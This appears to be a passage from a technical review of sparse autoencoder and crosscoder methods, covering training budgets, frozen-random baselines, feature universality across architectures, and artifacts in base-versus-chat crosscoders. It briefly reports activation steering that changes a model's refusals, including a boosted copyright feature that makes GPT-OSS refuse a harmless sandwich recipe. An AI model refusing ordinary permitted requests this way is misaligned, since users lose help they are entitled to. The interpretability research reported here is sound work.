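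More tokens don't reliably fix this problem. For the version with one shared a, the lead at layer 27 fell from 8.0 points at 50 million tokens to 6.3 at 500 million, and the ratio of live features fell from 3.26 to 2.39. Both designs had levelled off by 300 million tokens. Judged by a token-budget sweep, then, about a fifth of the early lead came from undertraining and the rest was a real difference between the designs. That holds for SAEs trained without an auxiliary loss, but it may not hold for the main public recipes, which include such a loss or something equivalent. Naihin and Stambler call these runs a stress test, not a recipe for use.

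The auxiliary loss doesn't guarantee a well-trained baseline either. When ordinary TopK replaced BatchTopK, 91.7% of the standard SAE's features died despite the loss. Gao and colleagues reported 7% dead features for their largest TopK SAE, so this baseline may have been poorly tuned.

### A probing lead without dead features

The cosine design still did much better at sparse probing with a single feature when there were no dead features and reconstruction was equal. On layer 18 with 500 million tokens, the standard design scored 0.667, averaged over three seeds, while the cosine design scored 0.808 with a shared *a* and 0.813 with separate ones, averaged the same way. The largest standard deviation was 0.013.

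Undertraining can't easily explain the cosine SAEs' higher scores. At layers 9 and 27, cosine SAEs trained on 50 million tokens scored 0.786 and 0.849, while a separately trained standard SAE with 500 million tokens scored 0.613 and 0.762. Dead features don't seem to explain the difference either. In a TopK variant that ranks features by absolute strength, holding the encoder directions at a fixed length cut the share of dead features from 92.4% to zero. Explained variance rose from 0.636 to 0.670, but the probing score fell slightly, from 0.690 to 0.668.

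However, the probing scores are hard to compare between experiments. The paper gives three different scores (0.530, 0.694 and 0.731) for the standard SAE on layer 18 with 50 million tokens, 65,536 features and 80 active per token. The cosine design's lead within each experiment is steadier, between 0.07 and 0.12. The standard design would appear to improve or get worse with training depending on which of the three scores we compared with the 0.667 at 500 million tokens, so a sweep needs the same evaluation at every token count.

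Naihin and Stambler also took a standard SAE and, without changing its weights, computed its features with the cosine score. Its probing score rose from 0.694 to 0.763, about the same as the 0.766 of an SAE trained with the cosine score. The opposite swap lowered the cosine SAE's score to 0.698. Explained variance fell by about 0.1 in both cases, so the standard SAE's gain in probing came with worse reconstruction. Still, the gain is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that most of the cosine SAE's lead comes from features the standard SAE never learned. At least at 50 million tokens, the standard SAE seems to have learned many of the useful directions already, but its scoring rule made them harder to use.

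### An advantage that survived ten times the tokens

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, tried a different way to prevent dead features. They noticed that the inner product of a feature's encoder and decoder directions is usually close to either 1 or 0, and that features near 0 tend to be the bad ones. Their method forces it to be 1 for every feature. If dᵢ is the decoder direction and vᵢ a freely trained vector, the encoder direction is

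wᵢ = vᵢ + dᵢ · (1 − vᵢ·dᵢ) / ‖dᵢ‖²

Multiplying both sides by dᵢ confirms that wᵢ·dᵢ = 1.

One study compared aligned and standard SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B after 50 million training tokens, with 4k, 16k and 65k features. The aligned SAEs reconstructed activations better at the same L0 and had almost no dead features. In the standard ReLU SAEs with 4k features, about 20% of the features were dead.

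They then repeated the comparison at 500 million tokens for the 65k dictionary on layer 12 of Gemma. The aligned SAE still beat their own standard SAE and also beat the public SAEBench checkpoints. This is good evidence that the ranking at 50 million tokens wasn't an undertraining artifact, at least in the one setting they repeated. They show the results only as curves, so it is harder to tell whether the lead shrank.

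The longer run doesn't rule out an effect of dead features. Weight tying, an older method that makes the encoder and decoder directions identical, provides a partial check because it also reduced the number of dead features. Its reconstruction was worse, so keeping features alive is not enough to improve reconstruction, and the looser constraint in aligned training probably helps in some other way. The advantage of aligned training also depended on the test. In spurious correlation removal on Gemma, standard training was slightly better up to about 110 active features per token, and aligned training was better above that.

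### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

All these comparisons assume that the tests respond to what an SAE has learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this by preventing parts of the SAE from learning. They trained three restricted versions on the same 500 million tokens as the full SAEs:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
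- A frozen encoder keeps its random directions, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The table shows their results, averaged over three seeds, for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and 160 active per token on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Causal editing is the RAVEL test.

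| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretability, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. The frozen encoder did much worse, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

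The paper's summary overstates the results when it says that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. It uses the frozen decoder's score for probing and the soft-frozen decoder's score for editing, but no single baseline comes close to the full SAEs on every test. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the full SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each setting had only three seeds, so some of the other differences may be real but too small to detect.

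The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular part of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Training can point that part in any perpendicular direction, so the vector can reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any target, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of the decoder's directions getting within a cosine of 0.8 of a given true feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but this doesn't rule out a cosine of 0.6. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a lot, and its good scores are weak evidence that the tests don't detect learning. The frozen decoder is a better check, though even its random directions were drawn to match the covariance of real activations.

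The most worrying result is in single-feature probing, where a frozen decoder came within 0.03 of a fully trained SAE despite explaining far less variance. This is probably partly because the probe uses the best of 73,728 features for each label, and some will match a common label by chance.

Causal editing can be an even worse test. An edit that does nothing scores 0.5. On Llama, one frozen-decoder SAE collapsed, explaining none of the variance and scoring at chance (0.500) on probing. It scored 0.485 at editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. On layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52. All these editing scores are close to 0.5, so the test measured very little in these two settings.

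### Recovery of known features

SAEs can also reconstruct activations well while learning the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the correct number of features and L0. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them very common.

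Undertraining could have contributed to this, because the rarest features appeared only about once in 300,000 examples and the experiment didn't vary the training budget. But it is unlikely to explain the results of a second version, in which every feature appeared about once in 160 examples. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in that version. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8, although the three weaker designs explained about 67% of the variance. The TopK result shows that the features were recoverable, so the other designs had probably converged to different dictionaries.

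TopK's advantage didn't carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions were again competitive. The artificial features also activated independently of each other, unlike those of a real language model. The experiment is therefore better evidence against relying on explained variance than for choosing TopK.

### SAEs on untrained language models

A related check trains the SAE as usual, but on an untrained subject model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its step-0 checkpoint, saved before any learning, and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they gave the trained model random noise in place of each token's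 usual vector.

Automated interpretability was measured on 100 features per SAE by asking a language model whether the marked tokens in a text activated the feature. On Pythia-6.9B, scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The trained and random models also tended to be closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control. The SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens, but a smaller set of runs on one billion gave similar results, so short training probably wasn't why the trained and random models looked alike.

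A random network can produce interpretable features because text is already structured. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a short list of active concepts and D contains their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same active concepts in new directions. Real transformers also contain nonlinear steps, but toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that such steps can preserve the structure or even make it sparser.

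The features did differ in ways that the scores missed. To measure how specific a feature was, they computed the entropy of its activation over tokens,

H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of about 2.1. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, which suggests more abstract features. In the random models it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. The authors don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from a trained model, only that average interpretability scores can't show it.

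Earlier work had found clearer differences. In a 2023 Anthropic study, interpretability scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. SAEs also found far more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. The first result fits the pattern in Pythia, where the gap between trained and random models was larger for small models. On the chess result, Heap and colleagues point out that useful concepts are often rare in language input but not necessarily in chess input, so a random chess network has less structure in its input to pass on.

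Tests of what features do inside the model may be more demanding. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and looked for features that affect whether the model continues a sentence with a singular or plural verb. Lowering one feature on plural nouns made the model favour singular verbs. They argue that features of the step-0 model are meaningless in the sense that text activates them and they affect the output, but these relationships follow no pattern a person could recognise.

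Even this kind of test needs a second check. One feature strongly promoted plural verbs when forced on. But in ordinary text such as "The dogs that the woman sees", its strength followed the noun inside the clause ("woman"), not the subject ("dogs"), so the model wasn't using it to make the verb agree with the subject.

### What a flat budget sweep shows

The frozen baselines help explain why many of Ghosh and colleagues' test scores could stay nearly flat across training budgets while the features kept changing. They also make it possible to judge a flat curve against the difference in score between a fully trained SAE and one with random directions.

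Suppose a sweep on layer 12 of Gemma finds that neither explained variance nor single-feature probing changes by more than 0.02 between 50 and 500 million tokens. Explained variance differs by 0.282 between the fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder, so 0.02 is only 7% of that difference, which is good evidence that reconstruction has nearly converged. The probing scores differ by only 0.029, so 0.02 is 69% of that difference. An SAE could make more than two thirds of the progress from random directions to a trained dictionary, as measured by probing, and the sweep would still look flat. The standard deviation of the probing score between seeds was about 0.026 for the fully trained SAE, so a single run per budget could miss the whole difference.

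The same problem affects comparisons between language models. If two models score equally on a test that barely separates either one from its untrained copy, the result doesn't show that they have similar features, however long the SAEs were trained.

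## Features compared across model families

Researchers compare models from different families by matching features according to the text that activates them, or by training one crosscoder on both models. Either way, part of any mismatch comes from the dictionaries, as it does between two SAEs trained on the same model.

### A transformer and a Mamba model

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, while Mamba carries a running summary, called its state, from token to token. The two models are otherwise well matched, with the same tokenizer, training text collection and activation length (768), though Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12. The team trained an SAE with an L1 penalty and 24,576 features on the activations after every layer of both models. They don't report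 how many tokens they trained the SAEs on.

To match features, they ran both models on a million tokens and recorded how strongly each feature responded to each token. If vᵢ is this list of strengths for Pythia feature i, and vⱼ the list for Mamba feature j, the similarity score is the best correlation with any feature in any Mamba layer:

ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(vᵢ, vⱼ)

They also compared Pythia's features with those of other SAEs on the same model and SAEs on a second Pythia-160M model that was trained from a different seed. The table shows the averages.

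| Pythia's features compared with | Mean best correlation | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 1 | – |
| Other SAEs on the same model | 0.806 | 0.194 |
| SAEs on the second Pythia-160M | 0.725 | 0.081 |
| SAEs on Mamba-130M | 0.681 | 0.044 |

The best of several hundred thousand correlations would be above zero even by chance. With random SAEs of the same width and sparsity, the average had less than a 1% chance of exceeding 0.196.

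Mamba's score of 0.681 is 0.319 below a perfect score of 1, but most of that gap also appears when the architecture stays the same. Comparing two sets of SAEs on one model already produces 61% of it, and comparing two training runs of the same architecture adds another 25%. Only the remaining 0.044, or 14%, is left to reflect the differences between Mamba and a second Pythia.

Even this small remaining difference depends on which model's features the matching starts from. When Wang and colleagues started from Mamba's features and looked for matches in Pythia, the average similarity was 0.74. Starting from the second Pythia's features gave 0.71, so by this measure Mamba resembles Pythia more than another Pythia does. They attribute this to Mamba's larger share of simple features, which are easier to match. The averages therefore don't show that changing the architecture makes features less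 similar.

For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the best correlation with a Mamba feature was within 0.05 of the best correlation with a feature in the second Pythia. Features with correlations near 1 mostly respond to single tokens. More abstract features usually score between 0.3 and 0.8, partly because two features can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. The team warned that crosscoders could misclassify such pairs as real differences. They found no feature that clearly belonged to only one architecture.

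### The same comparison with other SAEs and larger models

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with several changes, always including both baselines.

| Change | Other SAE seed | Other Pythia | Mamba | Other Pythia − Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.681 | 0.044 |
| L1 penalty doubled | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.720 | 0.046 |
| SAE width doubled | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.701 | 0.032 |
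| TopK SAEs | 0.726 | 0.680 | 0.643 | 0.037 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.792 | 0.055 |

The similarity to Mamba ranges from 0.643 to 0.792, but the difference in the last column stays between 0.032 and 0.055. The Mamba column alone doesn't show that architectures become more alike as models grow, because the baselines also rise and the remaining difference is slightly larger for the 2.8-billion-parameter models.

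The paper lists the number of training tokens as something to vary when checking whether SAE features are replicable, but these tests don't vary it. Longer training would probably raise all three scores, since it raises agreement between seeds on a single model. The difference in the last column may be less sensitive to training, but only if the SAEs on both architectures are about equally close to convergence.

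The SAE seed baseline covers only Pythia, so it can't be used to check how consistent Mamba's SAEs are. Suppose that two sets of SAEs trained on Mamba agreed at only 0.70. Under a standard rule for noisy measurements, the highest correlation to expect between Mamba and Pythia features would be the geometric mean of the two reliabilities, √(0.806 × 0.70) ≈ 0.75. The rule isn't exact for best-match scores, but it suggests that Mamba's 0.681 would then be about 0.07 below the expected maximum, rather than 0.125. Training a second set of SAEs on Mamba would give a measured value to use in place of the assumed 0.70.

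Undertrained SAEs can't explain one difference between Mamba and transformers, because the test that found it doesn't use SAEs. If a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, both architectures tend to predict B. Wang and colleagues replaced the input to Mamba's state at one position at a time with values from a text that had a different B. Doing this at the token after B lowered the model's score for B by 9 to 17 points, while doing it at B itself changed the score by at most 0.01. Mamba thus stores the pair one token later than a transformer does.

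### Similar arrangements of features

Even if two models have different individual features, those features could be arranged similarly. For example, features for emotions might lie close together in both models. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on several pairs of transformers. They paired features by how well their activations correlated, then removed features for punctuation and padding, pairs that shared none of their top five tokens, and pairs that were not one-to-one. Usually about 20% of the pairs remained.

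They compared the decoder directions of the remaining features in two ways, neither of which changes if one model's whole space is rotated:

- Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds the main directions in each set of features, then measures how well linear combinations of them can be made to correlate.
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of features within each model and correlates the two lists.

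SAE features from layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B had similarity scores of 0.70 on SVCCA and 0.195 on RSA. Shuffling the pairs reduced these scores to 0.009 and 0.0004. The similarity is clearly not due to chance, but it describes only the features that passed the filters. Beating the shuffled control is also a weak test, because it doesn't show how 0.70 compares with the score for two SAEs on the same model.

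Another control compared SAEs on Pythia-70M with SAEs on a copy whose weights, apart from the token embeddings, were random. Similarity was very low, which suggests that the structure of the text alone doesn't produce the matches. However, only about 1% of pairs passed the filters, so this comparison covers few features.

The SAEs were not trained alike in all the model comparisons. For Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, Lan and colleagues used public SAEs from EleutherAI, trained on about 8 billion tokens. Each had 32,768 features, but their expansion factors were 64 and 43. The Gemma SAEs all had 16,384 features. The SAEs for Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B differed in design, and one had 65,536 features while the other had 32,768. The Llama comparison gave an SVCCA score of 0.3 after filtering left 7% of the feature pairs. The unequal dictionaries may have lowered this score, although late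 layers of the other models had similar scores.

### Fewer matches with 100 million tokens

Lan and colleagues also trained their own SAEs for the Pythia models on 100 million tokens. Only 2 to 4% of feature pairs from these SAEs passed the filters, compared with 20 to 30% for the public ones. They attribute the gap mainly to shorter training. On Pythia-70M, the average feature fired about 98,000 times during training in their SAEs and 4 million times in EleutherAI's.

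The reconstruction scores showed little sign of a problem. The new SAEs explained 75% of the variance on average, and the paper describes their metrics as good. Someone with only these SAEs could easily have concluded that the two Pythia models share very few features.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training budget, though, because the new SAEs also used a different text collection and allowed 32 active features per token, while EleutherAI's allowed 16. The text alone matters, since SAEs trained on 100 million tokens from one collection differed noticeably from those trained on the same number from another. Training SAEs with the same recipe on 100 million and on 8 billion tokens would show how much of the drop comes from the budget.

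Seed baselines are just as hard to carry over between comparisons. Two of the 100-million-token SAEs on Pythia-70M, trained with different seeds, had an average SVCCA score of 0.376 between matching layers. Two SAEs on a one-layer model of simple children's stories scored 0.94 after about 123 million tokens. Baselines can therefore differ widely even when training budgets are similar, though the SAE designs differed too. Filtering also has a large effect, as removing features for periods and padding raised the second score from 0.73 to 0.94.

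The score of 0.35 between layer 2 of Pythia-70M and layer 3 of Pythia-160M looks low compared with 1 but is only slightly below the seed baseline of 0.376. That baseline comes from SAEs trained on about an eightieth as many tokens, so the two models may still differ more than the small gap suggests. SAEs trained from two seeds on 8 billion tokens would provide a fairer baseline.

### A crosscoder with features reserved for each model

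A crosscoder needs no matching step, but its training favours shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models usually lowers the loss more than one that helps with only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter this with a dedicated feature crosscoder. It divides the dictionary into features reserved for model A, features reserved for model B, and shared features S:

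x̂_A = Σ zᵢ dᵢᴬ, over features in A and S

x̂_B = Σ zᵢ dᵢᴮ, over features in B and S

Features reserved for model A can't help reconstruct model B, so training to reduce B's error doesn't make them shared. In the main runs, 5% of the 131,072 features were reserved for each model.

Researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The models split text differently, so the crosscoder trained on activations from points where both models had read the same text. One of the features reserved for Qwen represented topics that are politically sensitive in China. Qwen normally refused to discuss Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when they strengthened this feature and a more truthful answer when they weakened it. They also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text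 in GPT-OSS. Strengthening the copyright feature made GPT-OSS refuse even to give a recipe for a peanut butter sandwich.

These experiments are good evidence that the features affect behaviour. Showing that the other model has no equivalent is harder. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate map between the two activation spaces, used it to translate each feature's direction, and had a language model rate how similarly the original and translated directions changed the models' answers. A feature received the highest exclusivity score, 5, if the effects had nothing in common.

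Features for hiking trails, severe winter weather and the Django web framework all scored 5, although both models surely represent these topics. Another Llama feature made Llama talk about floating islands, but its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". This looks more like a bad translation than evidence that Qwen lacks the concept. The map is also trained, and undertraining it can make shared features look exclusive to one model. The paper claims only that a model has its own representation of a concept, not that the other model lacks the concept.

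### Seeds varied, training budget fixed

All six runs on Llama and Qwen used 100 million pairs of activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken varied the design, the number of reserved features and the seed, but not the amount of training. Each run processed about 205 million pairs at the stated batch size and number of steps, or about two passes over the data.

Their experiment on artificial activations suggests that stopping training early makes two models look more alike than they are. The data contained 2,048 known concepts, 2.5% of them exclusive to each model. In all three crosscoder designs tested, exclusive concepts appeared later in training than shared ones, though the delay was shorter in the dedicated design. The artificial concepts occurred far more often than typical features in the real runs. With five active concepts per example, the lower of two values the paper gives, the average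 concept appears about 2 million times in the 800 million training pairs, while the average feature in the Llama–Qwen crosscoder fired about 310,000 times.

Undertraining could also create false differences. Both models' reserved parts contained features for hacking instructions, violence and sexual content. The authors suspect that these are false positives, or that the two models implement the same safety behaviour differently. Training may also have been too short to merge these duplicates. A duplicated concept takes up two of the limited number of active features where one shared feature might do, so longer training could move it into the shared part. Finding fewer duplicates with more training would support this explanation.

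The results also varied a lot between seeds. The paper tracks 11 kinds of politically relevant features. The three runs that reserved 5% for each model found nine, three and four of them. Single runs that reserved 3% and 1% found three and two, and an ordinary crosscoder found two. The authors take this as evidence for the dedicated design and for reserving a larger share, but one run of each alternative is too few to show this when the seed alone can change the count from three to nine. Only the feature for sensitive Chinese topics appeared in all six runs. The American exceptionalism feature appeared in four of the five dedicated runs.

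Counting the reserved features wouldn't show which model has more unique concepts. Qwen had 5,129 live, interpretable reserved features and Llama had 4,133, but the crosscoder reserved the same number for each model by design, and 21% of Llama's were dead compared with 9.5% of Qwen's. Training the same crosscoder on two seeds of one model would show how many reserved features appear even when the architecture and training data are the same.

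### Mixture-of-experts, reasoning and diffusion models

Researchers rarely seem to report a budget sweep when they compare different kinds of language models. The sweep by Ghosh and colleagues covers three transformer families, but it does not match features between models. There may be exceptions in work on mixture-of-experts or reasoning models.

GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights on each token, while the DeepSeek model it was compared with uses all of them. But the two models also differ in developer, training data and size, so the features that Jiralerspong and Bricken found can't be attributed to this difference in architecture.

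Diffusion language models make it harder to define an equal training budget. They fill in masked tokens over several steps, and their activations change with how much of the text is masked. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) therefore trains SAEs for four such models on activations from the whole range of masking rates. An SAE on an ordinary model doesn't have to cover this variation, so the diffusion SAE may be further from convergence after the same number of tokens.

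*DLM-Scope* (2026) trains separate SAEs on masked and unmasked positions, which removes some of the variation but also splits the tokens between them. Its quick checks typically use one million tokens, which is only about 61 batches of eight 2,048-token texts, although the same setup can run with larger budgets. A fair sweep would compare SAEs on diffusion and ordinary models at several token budgets and report the diffusion results separately for each masking rate.

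## Features that seem to exist only in a chat model

A base model only continues text, and developers turn it into a chat model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, mostly on conversations. The two versions have the same tokenizer and activation length, so researchers can easily train one crosscoder on both. They hoped that this would reveal the features that fine-tuning adds, such as one for refusing harmful requests. Crosscoders seemed to find thousands of these features, but many were also present in the base model. The training loss had made them look exclusive to the chat model, so training the crosscoder for longer would probably not have corrected the error.

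### Three groups of features

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. When they compared the lengths of each feature's two decoder directions, the features fell into three clear groups. Each model seemed to have between 4,000 and 5,000 features of its own, and the two models shared the rest. Some of the base-only features represented conversations with an assistant that behaves unlike Claude, but most of the exclusive features had no obvious meaning.

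Minder and colleagues sort features by the score Δ. If b is the length of a feature's base direction and c the length of its chat direction, and c is larger, the score simplifies to

Δ = 1 − b/(2c)

A feature counts as chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. It counts as shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, which means the shorter direction is at least 80% as long as the longer one. It counts as base-only if Δ is at most 0.1.

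Other papers use the share c/(b + c), and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a corrected form of it. A feature with b/c = 0.2 has a Δ of 0.9 but a share of 0.83, so the same cut-off selects fewer features when applied to the share.

An independent team replicated the result by training a crosscoder with 16,384 features on Gemma-2-2B and its chat version. They used 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from conversations, and found the same three groups of features. By Minder and colleagues' cut-offs, this crosscoder has 265 chat-only features, 98 base-only features and 14,652 shared ones.

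Minder and colleagues then trained their own L1 crosscoder on the same layer of the same two models, with 73,728 features. It had 3,176 chat-only features, or 4.3% of the dictionary, compared with 1.6% in the replication. The models hadn't changed, so the percentage must depend partly on the crosscoder and its data. For example, the replication didn't use Gemma's own markers for the start and end of each turn, and many chat-only features respond mainly to those markers.

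### Complete shrinkage

The first fault in the L1 loss is that it can remove a feature's base direction even though the base model uses the feature. Suppose that whenever a concept is active, it adds a vector of length 3 to the chat model's activation and one of length 1 to the base model's, in the same direction. Let C and B be the lengths that the crosscoder adds to its two copies. The loss on these tokens is

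(3 − C)² + (1 − B)² + λ(B + C)

If λ is 2, copying both vectors exactly gives a loss of 0 + 0 + 8 = 8. The lowest loss is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, at C = 2 and B = 0. The true lengths give a Δ of 0.83, which is outside the chat-only range, but the crosscoder gives a Δ of 1. In general, the penalty removes any contribution of length λ/2 or less.

Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. It mostly affects the model in which a concept is weaker. They found that activation vectors had larger norms in the chat model, which may be one reason their L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only features and 1,437 base-only ones.

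The fault comes from a deliberate choice by Lindsey and colleagues, who added the two decoder lengths in the penalty because this helps to reveal features that belong to one model. They could instead have treated the two directions as one long vector with length √(b² + c²), where b and c are the base and chat decoder lengths. If c is 2, increasing b from 0 to 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1 but the combined length by only 0.0025. The sum therefore pushes small base directions toward zero much harder, whether or not the base model uses them.

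### Latent decoupling

The second fault, latent decoupling, can occur when two models represent a concept in the same way but don't always use it on the same tokens. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in both models on 60 tokens, only in the chat model on 20 tokens, and only in the base model on another 20. A good dictionary would have three features, one for each case. The crosscoder could instead learn one feature for each model, each active on 80 tokens.

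| Solution | Features needed | L1 penalty (in units of λ) | Total activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared, one chat-only, one base-only | 3 | 60 × 2 + 20 + 20 = 160 | 100 |
| One chat-only, one base-only | 2 | 80 + 80 = 160 | 160 |

Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly and have the same penalty, so the L1 loss doesn't favour either. The second uses one fewer feature, which could be an advantage when dictionary space is limited. But its chat-only feature is misleading, because the base model also represents the concept on 60 of the 80 tokens where the feature is active.

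A BatchTopK crosscoder limits the number of active features rather than their strengths, so it favours the first solution, which needs 100 activations instead of 160.

Minder and colleagues found signs of decoupling in their L1 crosscoder. It had 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only feature whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts, so some may reflect a real difference in when the models use a concept. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no chat-only feature with such a close match among features with a Δ below 0.6.

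### Testing a feature against both models

To detect both faults, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling, which measures how much of a feature's chat direction is present in each model. Let f(x) be the feature's strength on input x, d its chat decoder direction, and h(x) a model's activation. They look for the number β that minimises

Σ ‖β f(x) d − h(x)‖²

The solution is

β = Σ f(x) (d · h(x)) / (‖d‖² Σ f(x)²)

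They calculate β for each model and take the ratio

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

A ratio ν near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is about equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example, β is 0.5 for the base model and 1.5 for the chat model, so ν is 0.33. For the misleading chat-only feature in the decoupling example, β is 0.75 for the base model and 1 for the chat model, so ν is 0.75. The decoder lengths would give a Δ of 1 in both cases.

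The same calculation can distinguish the two faults. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction error, while decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction, where another feature represents it. Minder and colleagues calculate one ratio from the errors, leaving out the feature's own contribution, and another from the reconstructions. They accept a chat-only feature as genuine if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These cut-offs are a judgement call, because even a genuine chat feature can have a ratio above zero if it overlaps with other directions in the base model.

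### Counts under the two losses

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of the two Gemma models, each with about 100 active features per token. Both crosscoders made two passes over 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million tokens of conversations. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only features, compared with 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. The next table shows how many features appeared to belong only to the fine-tuned model. "False" means the ratio ν was above 0.6.

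| Fine-tuned model | L1: flagged | L1: false | BatchTopK: flagged | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma-2-2B chat, medical | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen-1.5B reasoning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

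The last row compares a small reasoning model from DeepSeek with a version that NVIDIA trained further by reinforcement learning. The 98.3% comes from only 59 features, but the medical model gives a similar figure. Both models were fine-tuned from models already trained for chat or reasoning, so there may have been few new features to find. If a crosscoder always produces some false positives, they will make up most of the flagged features when there are few real ones. The BatchTopK crosscoder found no exclusive features in these two pairs, so its lack of false positives there is only weak evidence that it avoids them.

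The 134 features also aren't a count of everything that chat-tuning added. BatchTopK doesn't push decoder lengths to zero, so a real chat feature may never reach a Δ of 0.9. In a stricter test that required both ratios below 0.2, 301 features passed in the BatchTopK crosscoder and 13 in the L1 crosscoder. That comparison may not be quite even, because the paper describes equal sets of 3,176 candidates, but 3,269 BatchTopK features pass a looser cut-off of 0.8.

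### What the L1 crosscoder had learned

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the exclusive features affect the chat model's answers. They added the features' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions remained from the ordinary chat model's. Adding all of a crosscoder's features closed 78% of the gap for the first few tokens of an answer and 59% over whole answers. The two crosscoders had almost identical results.

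Minder and colleagues then took the 3,176 features with the highest Δ from each crosscoder and ranked them by Δ. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap for the first few tokens and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. But when they ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

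The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned features that matter for chat behaviour, but its decoder lengths didn't identify them. Neither crosscoder fully reconstructed the chat activations, and over whole answers, the part they missed closed slightly more of the gap than the part they reconstructed.

### Why longer training may not help

The error in the shrinkage example doesn't depend on the training budget. More tokens would bring the crosscoder closer to the wrong answer, C = 2 and B = 0. In the decoupling example, more tokens wouldn't break the tie between the two solutions.

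The experiments are consistent with this. During its second pass over the data, the L1 crosscoder's explained variance on held-out text fell from 83.8% to 83.6% for the base model and from 85.2% to 84.9% for the chat model. This is only weak evidence, because features can keep changing after reconstruction levels off, and the team raised the penalty slightly between the passes.

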